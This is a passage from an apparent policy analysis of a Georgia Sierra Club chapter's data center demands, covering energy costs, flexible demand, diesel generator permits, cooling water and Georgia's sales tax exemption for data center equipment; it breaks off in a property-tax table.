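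Rough prices show why the two sides disagree about cost. Suppose solar costs $1.3 million per MW, batteries cost $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, and a gas plant costs $2.4 million per MW:

- **Solar and batteries:** 4,000 MW of panels and one night of storage would cost about $8.7 billion.
- **Gas:** A 1,000 MW plant would cost $2.4 billion, plus about $4.5 billion for 20 years of fuel at $4 per million British thermal units, a standard measure for gas. The total is $6.9 billion.
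- **Gas at twice the fuel price:** The total rises to about $11.4 billion.

Gas costs less than solar only at the lower of the two fuel prices. This comparison leaves out financing and maintenance. It also understates the cost of solar, because the campus would still run short of power during a few cloudy winter days, and covering those days with solar alone would require far more panels and batteries. Other clean sources could fill the gap, but Georgia has little wind, and the two newest reactors at Vogtle took 15 years from the PSC's approval in 2009 to completion in 2024. The federal tax law of July 2025 also ends subsidies for new solar farms much sooner than for batteries.

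Google has matched its yearly electricity use with clean energy since 2017, but measured hour by hour, it ran on about 66 percent carbon-free energy in 2024. In a 2024 study of the western United States, Princeton University researchers found that yearly matching did little to reduce the grid's long-run emissions, because the extra solar and wind farms largely displaced others that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions more but cost buyers more.

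Efficiency programs would help only modestly. Georgia Power sells roughly 85 million megawatt-hours a year to homes and businesses. Saving an additional 1 percent of that would free up enough electricity for a data center of about 100 MW, so offsetting one large campus would take ten years of such savings. Critics complained that the company's energy savings target had not changed in years (Utility Dive). But the 2025 settlement requires Georgia Power to test, in its 2028 plan, what happens if efficiency and flexible demand compete directly with power plants in its planning model (Georgia Public Service Commission). That could reveal low-cost savings the company has missed.

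Taken literally, the chapter's demand would require data centers to match their power use with clean energy every hour, since fossil fuels would cover any shortfall at night. To meet that standard for all new data centers by the early 2030s, Georgia would have to build solar and storage on a scale it has never attempted. Matching total use over a year is achievable for some campuses, but wouldn't by itself close a gas plant.

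The guardrail would also come too late for any approved gas plant that Georgia Power has already spent heavily on. It could have more effect on the 2,000 to 6,000 MW planned for 2032 and 2033.

### A clean energy charge on large customers

The chapter also wants utilities to charge data centers and other large customers a tariff to fund additional clean energy, but it doesn't propose a rate. If the PSC set the tariff at $5 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000 MW campus running constantly would pay about $44 million a year. If new solar power cost $10 per megawatt-hour more than the power it replaced, that money could cover the difference for 2,000 MW of panels, enough to match half the campus's yearly use. If solar were cheaper than the alternatives, Georgia Power ought to buy it without a tariff to fund it.

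Georgia Power's closest existing program is the Clean and Renewable Energy Subscription, or CARES. The company signs long-term contracts with solar farms, and customers subscribe to part of the output. In 2026 the Georgia Public Service Commission approved a version for projects that customers find themselves (*Order Approving CARES DG and CARES CIR Programs, Tariffs, and Customer Agreements*). Several customers can back one project together, which would help a data center company that wants a solar farm too large for it to back alone.

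CARES is voluntary, and its subscriptions are for renewable energy rather than for power in every hour. A data center that doesn't subscribe pays nothing toward new clean power, whereas the chapter's charge would apply to every large customer.

Two arrangements elsewhere go further than CARES while remaining voluntary:

- **Nevada:** Regulators approved a "clean transition tariff" in 2025, which the utility NV Energy had designed with Google. Google will pay for 115 MW of new geothermal power, which runs day and night, at a price meant to keep the extra cost away from other customers.
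- **Minnesota:** In February 2026, Google and the utility Xcel Energy announced a plan for 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and a 300 MW battery that can run for 100 hours. Google would pay for them through a special charge tied to a new data center.

Nevada's tariff helps finance plants that a utility might consider too expensive or risky for its ordinary customers. Georgia lacks Nevada's geothermal resources and Minnesota's wind, but it could use the same payment method to fund long-duration batteries or new nuclear power. But both deals depend on a rich buyer with its own climate goal. A developer that plans to rent out its building may have neither the money nor such a goal, and would contribute only if the charge were mandatory.

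A charge would need a rule defining which clean energy projects count as additional. Otherwise, Georgia Power could spend the money on solar farms it already planned to buy, and the charge would not make the grid any cleaner.

### What flexible demand could save

Utilities build enough power plants to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so a small cut in those hours can avoid a lot of construction. If a 1,000 MW data center cut its power use by 25 percent during the 44 most strained hours of the year, it would use 11,000 fewer megawatt-hours (250 MW for 44 hours). That is about 0.13 percent of the 8.76 million megawatt-hours it could use in a year, and it can reduce the peak capacity the utility needs by up to 250 MW.

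The cost to the data center looks small compared with the cost of building gas capacity. If its computers cost $30 billion and last five years, losing 0.125 percent of their work wastes about $7.5 million a year. Building 250 MW of gas capacity costs $600 million, at $2.4 million per MW. Some data center operators would lose more from an interruption, because those that rent space may owe their tenants penalties and often can't control the tenants' computers.

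If every data center accounting for the 7,900 MW agreed to the same 25 percent cut, Georgia Power could avoid nearly 2,000 MW of capacity, a little more than half of what the five new gas units provide. The utility would have to be certain that the cuts would happen. The saving would also shrink if a cold spell lasted longer than 44 hours or if several data centers simultaneously failed to respond.

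A data center can cut its demand on the grid by delaying work that isn't urgent, such as training an AI model, or by sending it to another region. It can also keep computing on battery power. Diesel generators would reduce grid demand too, but they would undercut the chapter's air pollution guardrail, so a flexibility rule would have to specify whether they count.

### The Duke University study

The best-known estimate of how much flexible load the grid could add comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, published in February 2025 by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They added a constant new load to several years of hourly demand in 22 large US grid regions and assumed this load would cut back whenever the total exceeded the region's past seasonal peak. They then calculated how much load each region could add for a given amount of energy lost to these cutbacks.

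"Rethinking Load Growth," a 2025 Duke University study, found that power systems nationwide had room for 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly energy, and 98 GW if they gave up 0.5 percent. Southern Company's territory, which covers Georgia Power and its sister utilities in Alabama and Mississippi, had room for about 8 GW at 0.5 percent. On average across the regions, customers giving up 0.5 percent would cut back during 177 hours a year, for about two hours at a time.

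The study doesn't show that Georgia can do without new plants, even though the 8 GW is almost exactly what the PSC approved for large customers. The 8 GW is spread over three states, and Georgia Power's large customers alone have committed to almost twice as much. Norris and colleagues also assumed the grid could supply a season's past peak at any time in that season. In practice, plants close for maintenance in mild weather and sometimes break down, and power lines in a particular place may be too weak to serve a campus. The researchers presented their figures as a first estimate and left detailed grid modeling to others.

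A further problem for the chapter is that flexible data centers would still use more than 99 percent of the energy they otherwise would, and existing gas and coal plants would run more to supply it. Flexibility would save money and reduce the need to build plants, but cutting emissions would still require new clean power.

### Tests at working data centers

Emerald AI, which makes software to control data centers' power use, tested the idea in Phoenix in May 2025. Its software slowed or paused less urgent jobs on 256 AI chips, cutting the chips' combined power use by 25 percent for three hours during high demand on the local grid. The more urgent jobs stayed within agreed performance limits.

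A second test took place in December 2025 at a London data center run by the cloud company Nebius. Emerald AI and the utility National Grid reported in 2026 that the computers had cut their power use by up to 40 percent in response to simulated grid problems. These tests show that AI work can slow down on command. But 256 chips use well under 1 MW, and a campus thousands of times larger has many customers, some of whom may not accept delays.

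Commercial contracts are better evidence that companies will accept limits on their power use. In August 2025, Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce AI work at its data centers when the utilities' grids are strained. A Texas law passed that year requires most new customers of 75 MW or more to accept cuts in a grid emergency. Emergency cuts help prevent blackouts, but they reduce the need for new construction only if planners can count on them in advance.

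Georgia has taken a smaller first step. In December 2025, the PSC ordered Georgia Power to ask large customers what contract terms and savings would persuade them to use power flexibly. The company and the PSC's staff had 120 days, until mid-April 2026, to report on whether another flexibility program was worthwhile. The order did not require them to create one.

The chapter's demand for flexible power use is so loosely worded that a data center could meet it by offering to cut its use by 1 percent for an hour. A usable rule would set what share of its power a data center must cut, for how many hours and with how much notice, and the penalty for failing to respond. Georgia Power could write those terms into new contracts and then plan for fewer gas plants in its 2032–2033 round.

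## Diesel generators, water and noise

Most large data centers keep diesel generators on site in case the grid fails. The chapter wants data centers to replace them with clean energy and batteries, or at least fit them with Tier 4 emissions controls and run them only in emergencies. The harm from the generators depends mostly on how many hours they run, and Georgia has published little about that.

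### Why data centers keep so many generators

When the grid fails, a data center's batteries take over at once, but they usually hold only a few minutes of power. Diesel generators start within seconds and then run the servers and the cooling that keeps the expensive chips from overheating, as AJC's *A new Georgia data center could be powered by RICE* (2025) explains. Diesel suits the job because tanks on site can hold a day or two of fuel and trucks can bring more.

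A large site can have more than 100 generators. QTS, a data center developer, plans more than 200 in Fayetteville and 236 in Augusta (Swartz, 2026, *Warnock, Johnson ask EPA to regulate diesel generators at data centers*). The company said it uses its generators only for "limited testing, maintenance and emergency events".

Records from Virginia support that description. The state legislature's research agency found that in 2023, data center generators in Northern Virginia emitted about 7 percent of the nitrogen oxides (NOx) their permits allowed. NOx irritates the lungs and helps form ozone smog and fine particles. Georgia permits require operators to log generator hours, so the state could produce a similar figure.

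### How Georgia permits them

Georgia exempts data center generators from its usual NOx standard for engines under certain conditions, according to a permit review for the state's Environmental Protection Division (EPD) (Prinsen, 2025). Each generator must run less than 500 hours a year, and only for testing and maintenance, when utility power is unavailable, or when the data center's own systems fail. From May through September, operators can test only between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., which limits ozone because ozone forms in sunlight.

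A big site that ran each generator for 500 hours would emit enough to need a much stricter permit, so developers usually accept a yearly cap on the whole site. The table compares a draft permit with two applications that EPD staff reviewed.

| Site | Generators | Yearly NOx cap | Full-power hours per generator under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Palmetto | 121 | 249 tons | About 70 |
| Northern Data, Maysville | 37 | 24 tons | About 20 |
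| Core Scientific, Dalton (draft) | 8 | 99 tons | About 410 |

The caps reflect legal thresholds more than local air quality. Microsoft asked for 249 tons to stay just below the level that triggers a stricter federal review, according to Levers (2025), who reviewed the application for EPD. Northern Data chose 24 tons partly to avoid further analysis of benzene, a carcinogen in diesel exhaust. As a result, Core Scientific could emit four times as much NOx as Northern Data with less than a quarter as many generators. Some developers cap fuel instead. One Fulton County project that Georgia EPD reviewed would burn no more than 927,643 gallons of diesel a year to stay under 99 tons.

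The chapter's demand that diesel generators run only in emergencies would change little, because Georgia's rules already come close to it. The Dalton draft, Georgia EPD's *Air Quality Permit*, allows 100 hours a year of testing and maintenance. Up to 50 of those hours can go to other uses, including supplying power when a grid operator needs help preventing a local failure. The draft sets no separate time limit for emergencies, though the site's overall caps still apply. A data center that ran its diesels just to relieve an ordinary summer peak would lose the state exemption, so diesel is a poor way to provide the flexible demand the chapter wants.

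### What Tier 4 would change

Federal rules let emergency generators meet the older Tier 2 standard, and most of those at data centers in Northern Virginia do, according to Virginia DEQ, the state's environmental agency. The chapter's Tier 4 demand would therefore make a real difference. These are the limits for large generators, in grams per kilowatt-hour:

| Pollutant | Tier 2 | Tier 4 | Reduction |
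|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 6.4, including some unburned fuel | 0.67 | About 90% |
| Soot and other particles | 0.20 | 0.03 | 85% |

The next table gives emissions in tons for a hypothetical site with 100 generators of 3,000 kilowatts each. The Tier 2 NOx figures use the manufacturer's rates that Levers lists for Microsoft's generators. The other figures are based on each engine emitting exactly its legal limit.

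| Use | NOx, Tier 2 | NOx, Tier 4 | Soot, Tier 2 | Soot, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of testing a month at quarter power, for a year | 6.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 hours of testing a year at full power | 302 | 22 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| One 48-hour outage at three-quarters power | 89 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The first row is closer to normal practice than the second, which includes every testing hour the Dalton draft allows. In a year with light testing and one long outage, the site would emit about 95 tons of NOx, more than 90 percent of it in two days.

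Tier 4 helps most in a long outage. Tier 4 generators control NOx mainly by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust, where a catalyst turns the NOx into nitrogen and water. The catalyst has to be hot to work, so a short test at low power may end before the catalyst removes much NOx. The first row therefore probably overstates the benefit of Tier 4 during testing.

### Permits judged one site at a time

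In their October letter to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Senator Warnock and Representative Hank Johnson wrote that Georgia's data center generators could together emit more than twice as much nitric oxide, the main part of NOx in exhaust, as Georgia Power's two large coal plants. They were describing generators that stay within state standards, so the comparison appears to be based on the emissions the rules allow. If Georgia's generators run as little as Virginia's, they actually emit far less.

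The letter also put the national health cost of air pollution from data centers at $6.7 billion in 2023 and $20 billion by 2028. The lawmakers took these modeled figures from a report by Senator Ed Markey. A 2024 study by researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, reached a similar total for the end of the decade, but most of that cost came from pollution by the power plants that supply data centers. These national totals are a poor measure of the risk to people who live next to the generators.

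A cumulative study could estimate the combined pollution from neighboring data centers. When EPD staff reviewed the Palmetto application, the modeling covered that site alone and two toxic pollutants, benzene and acrolein. It put the yearly average of benzene at up to 0.06 micrograms per cubic meter, against an acceptable level of 0.13. By this estimate, three identical sites close together could exceed that level, even though each would pass its own review. The model was cautious, since it assumed that each generator ran for 200 hours and stood near the fence. But nobody checked what happens when neighboring sites run their generators at the same time, as they would in a regional blackout.

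The chapter told the state in 2025 that the generators would worsen Atlanta's "already dangerous air pollution" (Sierra Club). Levers records that Fulton County met every national air quality standard, although meeting a standard does not remove all risk. Air monitors near the largest sites would help settle the disagreement. A useful study would also map all permitted generators, collect their logged operating hours, and model a blackout across metro Atlanta, including hourly levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can trigger asthma attacks.

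The chapter asks only for a study of existing generators and doesn't name a level of harm that would require action, so EPD could complete the study, find a problem and leave every permit unchanged.

### Can batteries replace diesel?

Batteries can replace diesel for a few hours at a reasonable cost, but not yet for days. At $250 per kilowatt-hour, the battery price used above to compare solar with gas, four hours of backup for a 300 MW site would cost $300 million, about the same as diesel generators if they cost $1 million per megawatt to install. Forty-eight hours of battery backup would cost $3.6 billion. For OpenAI's 3,200 MW campus, it would cost about $38 billion, nearly twice the announced price of the project.

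Google installed a battery of about 3 MW in place of diesel generators at a data center in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium. Microsoft chose batteries that can supply 16 MW for about 80 minutes for a site in Sweden. Both systems are tiny compared with what a new Georgia campus would need, and both depend on a grid that rarely fails for long.

Data centers in Georgia have to plan for longer outages. After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, some homes around Augusta went without power for more than a week. Large data centers usually connect to high-voltage lines, which utilities repair first, but few operators would risk relying on only four hours of backup power. A mixed system looks more practical, with batteries to cover short outages and help the grid on other days, and a smaller set of Tier 4 generators for long outages. The chapter's exception for diesel that a data center "must" use would allow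 this, and a rule could limit the exception to outages longer than, say, four hours.

### The gas plant in Covington

The California developer Serverfarm is building a data center in Covington, about 40 miles east of Atlanta, that is meant to use gas engines as its main power supply. VoltaGrid, a Houston company, is assembling 33 of them next door. They would supply up to 90 MW around the clock without using the grid. EPD told AJC that no other site in Georgia had a permit to use so many engines as its primary source of power.

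The companies applied for air permits in 2025 but began building before they had them. In June 2026 the Southern Environmental Law Center complained to EPD, relying on aerial photographs. Its *VoltaGrid and Serverfarm Enforcement Request* (2026) reported at least eight gas engines and 36 diesel generators already in place. State law requires a permit before construction begins (Kann, *Georgia’s first data center ‘pop-up’ power plant is breaking rules, groups say*, 2026). A day after Kann's story appeared, EPD cited the companies and ordered work to stop. The companies told regulators they had thought they could assemble the engines as long as they did not connect them to fuel or power systems.

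*State fines companies for ‘pop-up’ power plants for data center* (Swartz, 2026) reports that VoltaGrid agreed to pay $11,500 in fines and Serverfarm $31,000. The fines total about $470 per megawatt of gas power, too little to discourage a developer who wants to build quickly. The case also ended with a better permit, which matters more. EPD now treats the power plant and the data center as one source of pollution instead of two small ones, so stricter limits apply, and VoltaGrid can run no more than 30 engines at a time.

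EPD made those changes after a local nonprofit, Sustainable Newton, commented on the application and the draft permit. Its president, Maurice Carter, said that without public comment EPD would have issued the permit in March. But in July 2026 the EPA proposed to drop the federal requirement for public notice and comment on permits for smaller sources, which can include data center generators. *Georgia Air Permits Draw Data Center Backlash* (Jones, 2026) cites an Axios count of 20 such permits EPD had approved for data centers. Carter wants the legislature to keep the comment process in Georgia whatever the EPA decides. The chapter's list calls for transparency but does not mention comments on air permits.

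PSC members voted unanimously in August to hold hearings on whether the arrangement is legal, according to *Regulators to decide if Georgia law allows data center's pop-up gas power* (Kann, 2026). One Georgia law lets a facility generate electricity for its own use. Opponents argue that this law does not apply because VoltaGrid would make the power and Serverfarm would use it, and the companies called themselves separate entities in their permit applications. They also argue that VoltaGrid is not an electric supplier under the law and that the site lies in Georgia Power's territory. VoltaGrid denies breaking the law and says its opponents have no standing to start the case. EPD's decision to treat the two companies as one source might help VoltaGrid argue that they form a single facility, although air law and utility law use different tests. The PSC had not ruled by October.

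The chapter's guardrails conflict over this kind of plant. If a data center never uses the grid, other customers don't have to pay for a power plant to serve it, which meets the chapter's main consumer demand. But the data center also burns gas all year, close to homes. The air guardrail covers backup power, so only the clean energy guardrail would clearly forbid this.

### How cooling uses water

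Servers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water. Evaporating one liter carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a 1,000 MW campus that relied entirely on evaporation would lose about 9.5 million gallons a day. It would also drain some water to stop minerals from building up.

Few campuses would use that much, because designs differ:

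- **Cooling towers** evaporate water for most of the year. They use the most water and relatively little electricity.
- **Outside air** cools the servers in mild weather, and the system evaporates water only on hot days. Yearly use is low, but demand peaks when lawns and other customers also need water.
- **Dry coolers** work like a car radiator. They need very little water after the first filling but more electricity, especially in a Georgia summer.

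Developers often promise "closed loop" cooling, but the term can mislead. The water that touches the equipment may recirculate for years while a separate tower outside evaporates millions of gallons to cool it, so a county should ask how the heat leaves the site.

Dry cooling usually saves water, even after counting the water used to generate the extra electricity it needs. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If dry cooling raised the campus's electricity use by 10 percent, generating the extra power would evaporate about 480,000 gallons a day, a twentieth of what the evaporative system would lose.

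### What is known about water in Georgia

The best-known case is Meta's data center in Newton County. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the facility used about 500,000 gallons of water a day, roughly 10 percent of the county's total, and that some newer applicants had asked for as much as 6 million. A single campus using 6 million gallons a day would more than double the county's use, though developers may request more than they need.

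A couple living near the Meta site told the newspaper that sediment had damaged their well after construction began. Meta commissioned a groundwater study, which found that its data center was unlikely to be the cause. The couple's account cannot establish the cause, and some people will doubt a study Meta paid for. Independent tests of nearby wells before construction would have been much better evidence.

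The water utility in Fayette County discovered that QTS had used about 30 million gallons without being billed. QTS attributed the use to construction and says its cooling system recirculates water. The case is a strong argument for disclosure, because even the utility selling the water did not know how much the site was using. Data centers can reduce the strain on drinking water by cooling with treated wastewater, as Google's does in Douglas County, although the water that evaporates no longer returns to the Chattahoochee River.

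Power plants can use more water than the data centers they serve. Efficient gas plants supplying a 1,000 MW campus would evaporate almost 5 million gallons a day, and nuclear or coal plants with cooling towers would evaporate about 16 million. In *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, Van Brimmer (2026) counted 12 planned projects in the Savannah River basin. Six are hyperscale campuses whose combined energy needs would rival New York City's.

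If those campuses drew an average of 6,000 MW, roughly the city's demand, all from plants on the river, the plants would evaporate 29 million to 96 million gallons a day. In a severe drought, the dam above Augusta releases about 2.5 billion gallons a day, so the loss would be 1 to 4 percent of the flow. That would matter to fish and to cities downstream in a dry year. The actual loss will depend on which plants supply the power and how many campuses open.

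Local water supplies may be the tighter limit. Van Brimmer (2026) reports in *OpenAI in Georgia* that growth was already straining water supplies around Savannah before OpenAI chose Effingham County. Near the coast, the state restricts pumping from the main aquifer because seawater is seeping into it. Roberson noted that EPD declared a Level 1 drought response in April 2026. Level 1 is the mildest stage and mainly requires utilities to inform the public.

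### Is disclosure enough?

The chapter is right that much about data centers' water use is unknown, so its demand for disclosure is sensible. Georgia requires a state permit to withdraw more than 100,000 gallons a day from a river or aquifer, but a data center that buys water from a city doesn't need one, and its use appears only in the utility's records. HB 528, one of the bills the chapter backed in January, would have required data centers to report more (Sierra Club).

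A statewide cap on water use would be hard to set well today because a million gallons a day could be harmless on a large river and ruinous for a small county. A cap might also push developers toward designs that use more electricity.

The chapter's moratorium would end too soon, because building could resume once a reporting rule was in force, before new data centers had reported anything. A county that learned in 2030 that a campus used too much water would have little power to shrink the campus. The chapter could fix this without proposing a cap by calling for developers to state their expected water use on the hottest day before a local government votes, and for the water utility to confirm that it can supply that much in a drought. The reports should also name the cooling design and give peak use as well as the yearly total.

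### Runoff, noise and light

Sediment is mainly a construction problem. Clearing hundreds of acres exposes soil that rain can carry into streams, where it clouds the water and smothers fish eggs. In 2025 the BBC filmed a volunteer taking brown water from a creek downhill from a QTS construction site in Georgia, but one sample cannot show how much of the mud came from the site or how long the water stayed muddy. Georgia already requires erosion controls on large building sites, and a warehouse of the same size would cause similar runoff, so closer inspection would probably help more than a new rule for data centers.

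A data center's cooling fans run day and night for as long as it operates. Their low-pitched hum can bother people even when its measured volume is legal, because the usual decibel scale gives little weight to low-pitched sounds. Virginia's legislative researchers found that data center noise near homes was generally too quiet to damage hearing, though some residents said the constant hum harmed their well-being.

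The World Health Organization's 2018 guidelines link long-term exposure to road noise with heart disease and disturbed sleep, and recommend keeping average road noise below 45 decibels at night. A data center's hum at that level outside a bedroom could plausibly have similar effects, but few studies have looked at people who live near data centers.

Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so DeKalb County's proposal to widen its buffer from 500 to 750 feet would have cut noise by only about 3.5 decibels, which a listener would barely notice. Quieter fans, sound walls and a nighttime limit at the property line could reduce noise more. Georgia's ozone rule moves summer generator tests to hours when neighbors are asleep. Backup batteries would avoid the exhaust and noise of those tests.

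Laboratory experiments show that bright light in the evening delays sleep, and field studies show that outdoor lamps disorient insects and migrating birds. Other studies link outdoor light to poor human health, but its effects are hard to separate from those of traffic and other features of city life. The chapter is right that noise and light can do harm, but most of the evidence comes from sources other than data centers. Shielded lamps that point downward are a cheap remedy for light, and a county can require them in its zoning code without waiting for the state.

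## The sales tax exemption and what it returns

Since 2018, Georgia has let large data centers buy servers without paying sales tax. The chapter wants the legislature to repeal this exemption, and a state study supports its view that most data centers would have come anyway. But the chapter's figure of $3 billion a year covers two exemptions, and repealing only the one it names would raise little money before 2029.

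### What the exemption covers

Lawmakers created the exemption with HB 696, which became known as the "Switch bill" after a data center developer that lobbied for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). The exemption covers servers, related equipment and some construction materials, but not printers, repair equipment or prewritten software. To claim it, a data center, or a customer that installs its own servers in one, needs a certificate from the state revenue commissioner.

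The main study of the exemption is by Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, which the University of Georgia prepared for the state auditors. It lists the minimum investment and number of jobs, which lawmakers last changed in 2022:

| County population | Minimum investment | Minimum new jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50,000 | $250 million | 25 |
| 30,000 to 50,000 | $75 million | 10 |
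| Under 30,000 | $25 million | 5 |

A data center has seven years to reach the investment minimum. Each job must provide at least 30 hours a week and pay at least 110 percent of the county's average wage. The largest projects can easily meet these requirements. OpenAI's $20 billion campus would cost 80 times the highest minimum but need only 25 jobs to qualify.

The exemption expires on December 31, 2031, according to Alston & Bird's *Georgia General Assembly Proposes Bills to Curb Sales Tax Exemptions* (2026). Justice and Shepherd give 2033, but a later state estimate also uses 2031.

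A data center's building and electrical systems can last more than 20 years, but operators replace most of their servers every three to five years, so the exemption keeps costing money after the data center opens. Fortune (2026) cites a Tax Foundation finding that equipment purchases at a $5 billion data center could easily exceed $1 billion a year.

### What one purchase costs

Justice and Shepherd combined data from four large projects in metro Atlanta to describe a typical complex. It has three buildings that hold $1.81 billion of servers and electrical equipment. Georgia's sales tax is 4 percent, and local sales taxes average another 3.49 percent, according to Griffin and Dunn (2026), in *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408 (LC 59 0253)*. If all the equipment qualifies, the exemption costs:

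- **The state:** $72 million
- **Local governments and schools:** $63 million
- **Total:** $135 million

If the complex opened in 2023 and replaced everything every four years at the same price, it would buy equipment in 2023, 2027 and 2031 and save about $406 million before the exemption expired.

### Why the cost estimates differ

Three estimates of the tax that Georgia gives up appear often in the debate:

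| Estimate | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $625 million in 2026, rising to $867 million in 2030 | December 2025 | State tax under the 2018 exemption |
| $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2026 | Early 2026 | State and local tax under two exemptions |
| About $3 billion in fiscal year 2027 | Early 2026 | State and local tax under two exemptions |

The first estimate comes from Justice and Shepherd, who used companies' exemption applications and reports along with a national database of data centers. News reports often round their 2030 figure to $800 million, which is close to their net figure of $780 million. The net figure subtracts the new state tax they expected from data centers that the exemption attracted.

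The $2.5 billion figure comes from the Governor's Office of Planning and Budget. Eight months earlier, the state had expected to give up only $327 million that year, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) reported. The budget office projected that the cost would nearly triple between fiscal years 2025 and 2027, from just over $1 billion. Good Jobs First publicized the office's report, so the group's $3 billion figure is probably the state's projection, not an independent estimate.

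The other exemption covers computer equipment for technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on it. The exemption will cost the state about $145 million in 2026, according to Tagami (2026), in *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*.

These differences in scope explain less than half of the gap for 2026. Adding local tax to Justice and Shepherd's $625 million brings it to about $1.17 billion. The computer equipment exemption, with local tax, adds roughly $270 million, for a total of $1.44 billion. This is about $1.1 billion less than the budget office's figure.

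The rest of the gap must come from different assumptions about how much equipment companies will buy. At a combined tax rate of 7.49 percent, $2.5 billion in lost tax implies purchases of about $33 billion, while the two university studies together imply about $19 billion. Justice and Shepherd had to estimate purchases for companies that had not filed their annual reports, and they based their projections largely on new construction, so their figure may leave out many replacement servers. But the budget office's previous estimate was too low by a factor of almost eight, so its new estimate also deserves some caution.

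The chapter wrongly attributes the whole $3 billion to the 2018 exemption. Lawmakers also could spend only the state tax portion, about $1.6 billion. The rest would go to counties, cities and school districts.

### Would the data centers have come anyway?

Justice and Shepherd estimated that 70 percent of Georgia's data center activity would have happened without the exemption. They used a fixed effects regression, which compares each state with itself over time so that permanent differences between states do not distort the result. They also accounted for changes in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers.

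The estimate is uncertain because the researchers had no direct count of data center jobs in each state and estimated employment from the size of the buildings. They gave no margin of error and called the true share "ultimately unknown". Three years earlier, the same institute had assumed that only 10 percent of the activity would have happened anyway, a figure it borrowed from a Virginia study because it had no Georgia data.

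Other research is consistent with the new estimate. A 2018 study by the Upjohn Institute, a research group in Michigan, estimated that 75 to 98 percent of companies that received incentives would have made the same choice without them (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Data center companies usually look first at electricity, natural disaster risk and fiber lines, and consider taxes only after they have a short list of sites.

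Taxes could still decide between two similar sites on that list. At least 37 states, including most of Georgia's neighbors, offer some kind of data center incentive. If Georgia repealed its exemption while they kept theirs, it could lose more than 30 percent of future projects. Past data cannot rule this out, because Georgia has not been without an exemption while its neighbors had one since the AI boom began.

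The exemption costs Georgia revenue only on data centers that would have come without it, because the others would have paid no sales tax in the state. In 2025, the state waived $474 million in sales tax. If 70 percent of the data centers would have come anyway, it lost about $332 million of that. The state also collected about $42 million in taxes from the activity that the exemption attracted, so its net loss was about $290 million.

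Under the old assumption, the state would have had a net gain of about $77 million. The state breaks even only if the exemption is responsible for about 77 percent of data center activity. Even if the true share were double Justice and Shepherd's estimate of 30 percent, the exemption would still lose the state money.

### Jobs and economic growth

In December 2025, state auditors credited the exemption with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 in data center operations. GPB (2026) reported that they cut both figures by more than two-thirds in January. The corrected summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), gives 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 in operations.

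The new figures are exactly 30 percent of the old ones. The auditors had at first counted the jobs from every data center, including those that would have come anyway. The correction applies the 70 percent finding to jobs, though the chapter's January statement presented it as additional bad news (Sierra Club). The correction did not reduce the number of people who work at Georgia's data centers.

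Data centers directly employed only about 1,870 permanent workers in 2025. The auditors' original figure of 5,471 operations jobs also counted jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages.

Even in the corrected study, the exemption added more to Georgia's economy in 2025 than the state would have added by collecting the $474 million and spending it on schools, health care and other services. The exemption added about $1.33 billion, compared with about $625 million from the public spending. The number of jobs would have been about the same, at slightly more than 10,000 in each case.

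Most of the data center exemption's benefit comes from construction, which is temporary. A November 2026 study of the computer equipment exemption, also by the University of Georgia, found that each dollar of tax given up added at most 47 cents to the economy, compared with the $2.86 that Justice and Shepherd found for the data center exemption between 2018 and 2030. The companies in the newer study mainly replace equipment they already have, and about 82 percent of the tax break goes to goods from outside Georgia.

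As Georgia's data centers age, more of their exempt spending will go to replacement servers and less to new buildings. The return on the 2018 exemption will probably fall toward the lower figure, unless construction keeps growing as fast as it has.

The industry's figures are much larger. The Data Center Coalition says data centers support more than 176,000 jobs in Georgia and pay more than $1.8 billion in state and local taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026). The job figure is about five times the auditors' uncorrected total, so the coalition must be using a broader definition. Neither figure measures what Georgia would lose by repealing the exemption, because both include data centers that would be in the state anyway.

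The evidence on construction work is stronger. Kenny Mullins, who leads a council of building trades unions in north Georgia, said data centers support 25 million hours of work. That equals about 12,500 full-time jobs. Justice and Shepherd estimated 15,809 construction jobs for 2025, at an average wage of about $78,000. If 30 percent of those 15,809 jobs depend on the exemption, repeal would put about 4,700 at risk. Mullins said ending the exemption early would break a promise to the industry and its workers.

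### Property taxes

Supporters of the exemption argue that Georgia gets the money back through local property taxes. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center operator Equinix, called it "effectively a tax sourcing question", with the revenue moving from state sales tax to local property tax.

Data centers pay a lot of property tax. The typical complex in Justice and Shepherd's study would owe $33.6 million a year before local tax breaks and $27.8 million after them. Lynn McKee, who directs the commercial real estate program at Georgia State University, said data centers in rural areas can bring in property tax equal to about a third of a county's budget. Covington plans to eliminate its local property taxes and rely on revenue from nearby data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia risks competitive advantage with bills that curb data center growth* (2026),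 which argues against the repeal bills.

But the property tax does not fully replace the sales tax. Over four years, the typical complex would pay about $111 million in property tax, compared with the $135 million in sales tax it avoids on one set of servers. The actual property tax would be lower because the servers lose value each year, and the state gets almost none of it.

Local governments have more reason than the state to like the exemption. Suppose ten of these complexes would come to Georgia with the exemption and seven without it. Over four years, local governments would collect:

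| | Ten complexes, exempt | Seven complexes, taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | $1.11 billion | $780 million |
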